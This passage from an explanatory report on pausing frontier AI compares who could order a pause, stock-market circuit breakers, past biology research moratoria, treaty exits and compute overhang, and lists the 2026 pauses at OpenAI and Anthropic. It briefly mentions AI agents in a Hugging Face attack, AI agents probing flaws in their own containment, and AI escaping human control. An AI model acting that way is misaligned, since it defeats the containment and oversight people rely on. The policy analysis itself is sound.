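| Court | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months or years | What the parties present | Least | Lawsuits by rivals |
| Several states | Months or years | Poor, and each side doubts the other | Strong: each wants an advantage | Using inspections to spy, or a veto to bargain |

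Executives and officials tend to err in opposite directions, so they need different checks. An executive who wants to continue can play down the evidence, so the best protection is to have an outsider see it too. An official can stop a company for reasons that have little to do with safety. A published test and a right of appeal protect against this, but the order against Fable 5 had neither.

Boards are a middle option, but an ordinary company board has little independent knowledge and is responsible for the company's success. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a stronger board for a single, centralised project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Its members would be technical experts, and Congress would give them legal authority to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Members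 could refuse more easily if they did not depend on the project's profits or managers.

Under the same design, technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. This shortens the delay between an engineer's suspicion and a decision, which was the weak point at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It also increases false alarms. If 20 people could stop the work, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so wrongly in a given month, the chance of at least one needless stop that month would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That is tolerable if a stop lasts an hour while colleagues check the evidence, but a month-long stop would be expensive.

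In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed very different roles for government agencies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse one. The think tank adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to assess models against them. An agency that could block deployments but lacked these definitions and institutions would have to improvise, as the Commerce Department did.

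Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that legislation is especially slow. The Fable 5 order shows that an agency can act faster when it already has a power it can use, because officials can apply an existing rule in an afternoon.

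An agency would still know less than the company. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government the final decision, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Judges know even less and usually act only when somebody sues, so they are better suited to reviewing a pause than starting one. States acting together could bind everyone, but any of them could delay a decision by refusing to agree.

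The speeds in the table suggest how to divide the work. The company's own staff would stop a run at once, an agency could extend the stop to other companies for a short period, and a court would review the agency's reasons soon afterwards. States would agree on the trigger in advance, since they could not negotiate one during a crisis.

### Stock-exchange trading halts

A rule can also take the decision out of everyone's hands. American stock exchanges use such a rule, called a circuit breaker, which stops all trading when prices fall by a set amount. MarketBeat gives the levels, which refer to the fall in a major index from the previous day's close:

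| Fall in the index | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced the circuit breaker rule after the crash of October 1987, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The circuit breaker stopped trading once in 1997 and on four days in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

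Fixed trigger levels need regular adjustment. In 1997 the first trigger for the stock market circuit breaker was a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which by then was a drop of only about 4.5%. Regulators switched to percentages and raised the first level to 10%, so the breaker did not trip during the Flash Crash of May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. Regulators then lowered the levels and changed the index to the S&P 500. A fixed limit on training compute also becomes outdated.

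Critics have long suspected that a known threshold for halting trading brings on the fall in prices it is meant to contain. Investors who see prices nearing the threshold may sell quickly while they still can, pushing prices past it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a theoretical model that MIT Sloan describes, a halt forces investors to hold their shares, unable to respond to news. Prices in the model become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the probability of a halt rises faster and faster.

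China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm the fear. After sharp sell-offs the previous year, its exchanges introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. The levels were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker after it closed the market on two of its first four days.

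The American halts of March 2020 gave researchers better data, though only from four days:

- The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell quickly and at an increasing rate as they neared the 7% level. It also cites the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market then stabilised near that level for most of the day.
- *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which used detailed records of trades and quotes, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Afterwards returns stabilised and trading became cheaper.
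- *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after trading reopened, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

Faster falls near the threshold are weak evidence of a magnet effect, because bad news can cause both the faster fall and the halt. Records of what traders did are more direct evidence, and they count against a rush to trade before a halt. However, the halts did not reverse the losses. The S&P 500 ended the first two of those days down 7.6% and 9.5%, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020).

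AI developers might have a stronger reason to rush than traders, who usually wait only 15 minutes if they fail to sell before a halt. A developer might have to wait months to finish a training run interrupted by a pause. As companies neared a shared threshold, they could hurry to complete runs, release models or move their best systems into internal use. They would gain less from hurrying if the rule also covered work already under way, or if a warning level well below the threshold triggered inspections without requiring anyone to stop. China's exchanges, by contrast, left only two percentage points between a short halt and a full closure.

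Exchanges also have two advantages an AI regulator would lack. Everyone can see the index, and the exchanges control the machines that run trading, so a halt takes effect for everybody at once. Until inspectors can measure AI capability almost as openly, an automatic trigger would depend on numbers reported by the developers themselves.

### If AI is a normal technology

Some critics object to preparing for drastic stops at all. The best-known statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but left people in control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because hospitals, companies and governments adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

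Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The harms would then be familiar ones, such as inequality, and restricting frontier work to a few companies would worsen them by concentrating power. It would also leave fewer people able to study AI's faults and build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They accept firm rules for specific dangers, and give the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash as an example.

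*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in the Breakthrough Journal, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. Its authors, who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, want people to examine the actual routes to disaster, and expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either side thinks. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but still find the attack worrying because software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. On that view, the right response to the incident would be better isolation and monitoring of tests, both of which OpenAI pursued.

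This position faces a harder question if AI begins to improve itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Engineers can't learn from a self-driving car's failures in real traffic until it drives there, and people may refuse to be test subjects. AI research depends less on the outside world, since many experiments run entirely on computers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

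Supporters of pacing reply that people may recognise such a discontinuity only after it has begun. At a hypothetical rate of doubling every four months, a measure of capability would grow eightfold in the year a legislature might need to pass a law. Amodei wants to slow development to give work on preventing risks time to keep up. Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and the companies' poor security are already enough evidence for slowing down, and that a mature science of risk would come too late.

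This reply makes a persuasive case for acting before there is proof, but it doesn't settle how drastic the action should be. Someone who thinks that only one model in a thousand is dangerous could still accept a pause of a few days after a failed test, because little would be lost, and reasonably reject a halt of several years on the same evidence. Sceptics also have a reason to help design the less disruptive measures. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it would be a blunder to stop AI and restart it from a worse position, but still expects governments to try to slow AI soon, and warns that without workable designs they will adopt a flawed one.

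## How a pause ends

A pause may end before it has served its purpose, as when OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026 and another of its models reached the internet 23 days later. It may also continue after the reason for it has gone, because an official who lets work resume takes the blame if there is an accident, while few people notice the medicines or products that a needless pause prevented.

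Each extra month of a pause may also add less safety than the one before. In Gan's model of two rival countries, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race. If both pause for a year and continue safety research, it falls to 27%. With a two-year pause it is 7%, with three years 2.3%, and with four years 1.5%, so the fourth year removes less than one percentage point. If the first country to finish cannot end the danger from the other's AI, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after a two-year pause.

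### Default rules

People will often disagree about whether a pause has achieved its purpose, so the rule for what happens while they disagree matters a great deal.

| Default rule | If nobody can agree | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause expires on a date unless the parties renew it | Work resumes | Developers, and others who want to resume | The date may come too early |
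| The pause continues until developers pass a test | Work stays stopped | Opponents of the work, and rivals who are behind | The test may be too hard, or measure the wrong thing |
| Work resumes in stages, safest first | Work stays at the current stage | Developers whose work falls in the early stages | Somebody has to rank the risks correctly |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months of the pause preparing to speed up. The date also lets lobbyists know when to press for a decision.

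*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares rules that fix the length of a delay with rules that limit risk. How productive safety research turns out to be determines the remaining risk under the first kind of rule and the length of the delay under the second. In the paper's scenario, a risk limit that delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity delays it by 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

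A government may want to promise both a safe restart and a short delay. Gan's scenario gives the conditions under which that is impossible:

1. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. With all its computing power on safety research, a developer needs just under three months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total.
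3. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the lead over a rival allows 12 months of delay, so the developer has 30 months.
4. Since 17.2/30 is about 0.57, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

Nobody has measured this productivity for AI, and Gan's numbers come from a scenario. Even so, a government that announces an end date and a safety standard together should say which one takes priority if they conflict.

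### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists have already used a staged restart. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some feared that these bacteria could spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would give bacteria self-copying DNA carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other would join self-copying DNA to DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses.

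The letter asked for a delay only until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading. It advised caution about a third type of experiment, linking animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop. It also called for a meeting to discuss the risks. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the cloning method and had much to gain from its use, also signed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

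About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end most of the moratorium. They had worked out how to contain the hazards, though they had little new evidence about the hazards themselves. One idea was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into classes on that basis and kept the most dangerous ones on hold.

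In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines, with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of experiments that remained forbidden. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Much of the reassuring evidence came later. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory and found that the DNA was far less infectious than the virus. The 1974 letter had asked people to put off this kind of experiment. The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s.

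Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered the federal guidelines insufficient and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents had reviewed them. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think that the fears were exaggerated and the moratorium was a mistake. Later scholars objected that Asilomar had addressed laboratory safety but not biological weapons or the ethics of altering living things.

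The case supports releasing work in stages, because each stage produced evidence for the next. It is weaker evidence that AI developers would stop voluntarily. Scientists who signed the letter risked losing a discovery to a rival, whereas AI companies could lose customers and investors too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes this point about Asilomar, noting that commercial rivals rarely hold back. A bacterium in a sealed laboratory is also easier to contain than an AI agent that can look for flaws in its own containment.

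### The virus-research pauses

Researchers who study dangerous viruses have paused and resumed their work several times. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, influenza researchers promised to halt such work for 60 days. The halt lasted a year, and the researchers lifted it themselves.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" research. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The White House asked researchers who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had let ten of them go ahead as exceptions.

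The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Meanwhile, a consulting company, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks and benefits, though it had little data on how often laboratory accidents happen. A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of the research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, and that existing rules did not cover all of it.

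The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing projects before funding them. The department set eight criteria, including that a project's benefits had to justify its risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The pause therefore ended because officials had a way to judge each project, although no one had shown that the research as a whole was safe.

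Some critics thought the procedure was too weak. The department did not name its reviewers, and the public learned from a 2019 news report that it had approved two influenza projects in 2018. Only a handful of projects went through the review. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch welcomed the procedure as a small step forward but said that this research had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. During the pause, virologists had complained that its broad wording also stopped useful work, such as developing animals for testing MERS treatments.

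The dispute returned after the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and gave his science office 120 days to write it. The deadline passed that September without a policy. Because the order set no end date for the suspension, researchers had to wait for officials who faced no penalty for being late. A government that pauses research until it writes a new policy could avoid this by stating what happens if it misses the deadline.

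### The exit from an agreement between states

Finke examines how states might end an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker AI powers have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. States could then raise the limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once.

Older treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies how to tell whether it has achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It has expired, but the weapons it limited still exist.

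The right exit condition depends on what the agreement aims to prevent. Finke does not derive a separate rule for each aim, but the paper's examples suggest these pairings:

| Danger | Possible condition for raising the limit |
|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Researchers can prove that a capable model meets safety requirements, or can explain its outputs completely |
| Someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe | Well-paid testers cannot get harmful answers from a capable model within a fixed time |
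| AI disrupts economies or relations between states | Each government submits a plan for dealing with it |
| Developers race one another | Governments create a single, monitored AI project |

None of these would be enough alone, as Finke acknowledges. The second also shows how a test can give the wrong result. In one trial Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a pause that ended after the first result would have ended too early.

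Finke grades seven types of condition for ending a pause by how well they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have worked before. Only progress in preparedness, which covers the first three rows of the table, gets a high grade for tracking the danger. A fixed time limit gets a low grade for tracking the danger but high grades for verification and precedent. A period without AI incidents is easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

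A single state may also be able to block the restart. If the agreement can end only after a particular country joins the global AI project, that country can keep everyone else under the limits by staying out. Requiring every signatory to approve would similarly let any one of them block the restart. An agreement between NATO's 32 members and China, for example, would need 33 votes to end. If each government had an independent 95% chance of accepting that the danger had passed, the chance that all 33 would is 0.95³³, or about 18%. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher, but a government that wanted trade concessions could still withhold its vote. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide instead, which would give the others less reason to join.

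Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, subject to the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any state could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so a signatory could respond if an outsider started building one.

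This design prevents a permanent veto over the restart but lets one party easily end the pause. A state that wants to resume can refuse to agree on conditions or on an extension. It can also withdraw, and if the United States or China did so, the other would probably follow. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all its members by giving two years' notice in 1934. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

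### Overhang

Overhang is the progress in chips, algorithms or data that accumulates during a pause and could make the restart abrupt. It builds up as follows:

1. A government stops developers from training larger models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms.
2. Developers use the new chips to serve customers, or store them.
3. When the pause ends, they can use all these improvements in one training run.
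4. The first new model may therefore be much more capable than the last one, with no models in between for people to study.

The table uses the growth rates from the earlier examples (chips double every six months, and algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year). It assumes developers use the same share of their chips for each large run.

| Length of pause | Growth in chips | Gain from algorithms | Effective size of the first run, compared with the last |
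|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |

Without the pause, developers would have reached the same size of training run in several smaller steps. The restart brings AI back towards its earlier trend in one large step, and the size of that step makes it dangerous. Critics conclude that a pause can be harmful, because the large step is poorly understood and each smaller one would have given a chance to notice problems.

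A pause may also delay development by less than the length of the pause. Gan assumes that research speed doubles each year as the supply of chips grows, and that development without a pause takes 18 months. The total research needed is then proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. If developers pause for the first 12 months, they reach that total when 2^(*t*/12) − 2 = 1.83, where *t* is the number of months since the start. They finish at month 23.2, so the 12-month pause delays completion by 5.2 months.

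One reply is to limit the inputs as well, as MIRI's treaty would. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed, so its Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The project also points out that companies barred from training could stockpile data for later use. But companies that cannot train may buy fewer chips, which would reduce the overhang. Gan's model leaves out this effect because supply in the model grows at the same rate whatever the rules are.

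Restarting in steps deals with the problem more directly. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally uses half its computing power to make models more capable. After a year's pause it has four times as many chips, so it can follow its original schedule, 12 months late, with an eighth of its computing power. If algorithms had also improved threefold, that share would have to fall to about 4%. Auditors would need to check how the developer used the rest of its computing power, and the developer would have a strong incentive to ask for a larger share for capability work.

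A developer could spend a year on safety research alone, then follow the old schedule and put all its spare computing power into safety. Gan calculates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. But customers would get no service until month 30, which no company is likely to accept voluntarily. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a plan that is less disruptive for customers also leaves an 8% risk. The developer would do 7.5 months of safety research, then begin development with 21% of its computing power on capability, 40% on safety and 39% on customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

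There has never been a long pause in frontier training, so there is no direct evidence of what happens after one. OpenAI's halts of 11 days and two weeks were too short for much overhang to build up. Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days is consistent with overhang, but it also comes from a model. The computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is good evidence that resources would accumulate during a pause, but not that using them all at once would be dangerous.

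In Gan's model, overhang can even reduce the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the period still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers wait while their models are fairly safe and then spend less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during the pause is already dangerous. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of development at most doubles the danger per month. If accidents become more likely than that because testers cannot keep up, an early pause could also increase the risk. Overhang is therefore a stronger argument against restarting at full speed than against pausing.

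### How the 2026 pauses ended

| Pause | How it ended, or is due to end | Restart criteria published beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June | None |
| OpenAI's two-week halt to RL training | OpenAI resumed by 18 August | None; it disclosed the halt afterwards |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | OpenAI resumed on 28 August | General aims, ten days earlier |
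| OpenAI's September halt | OpenAI resumed on 1 October | A general aim, stronger containment |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | OpenAI's safety standards, with no stated score |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Anthropic resumed most by 31 August | Only for the rest: manual review or an updated classifier |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Planned for January 2027 | An earliest date, but no test |
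| Anthropic's hold on new releases | No date on 30 November | A general aim, better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Automatically, after 14 days | Yes, a fixed period |

Only the 14-day wait has a complete rule that outsiders could apply. Whenever a pause has ended, the company or department that began it made the decision. The scientists who called for a moratorium in a 1974 letter also ended it themselves, but they had stated their conditions at the start and debated the restart at a meeting that journalists attended.

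Some of the missing criteria would be easy to publish. Anthropic could state what share of misuse it must detect before it resumes releasing new models. OpenAI could state the alignment scores GPT-6.1 Astra must reach, with an outside evaluator keeping some of the test questions secret.
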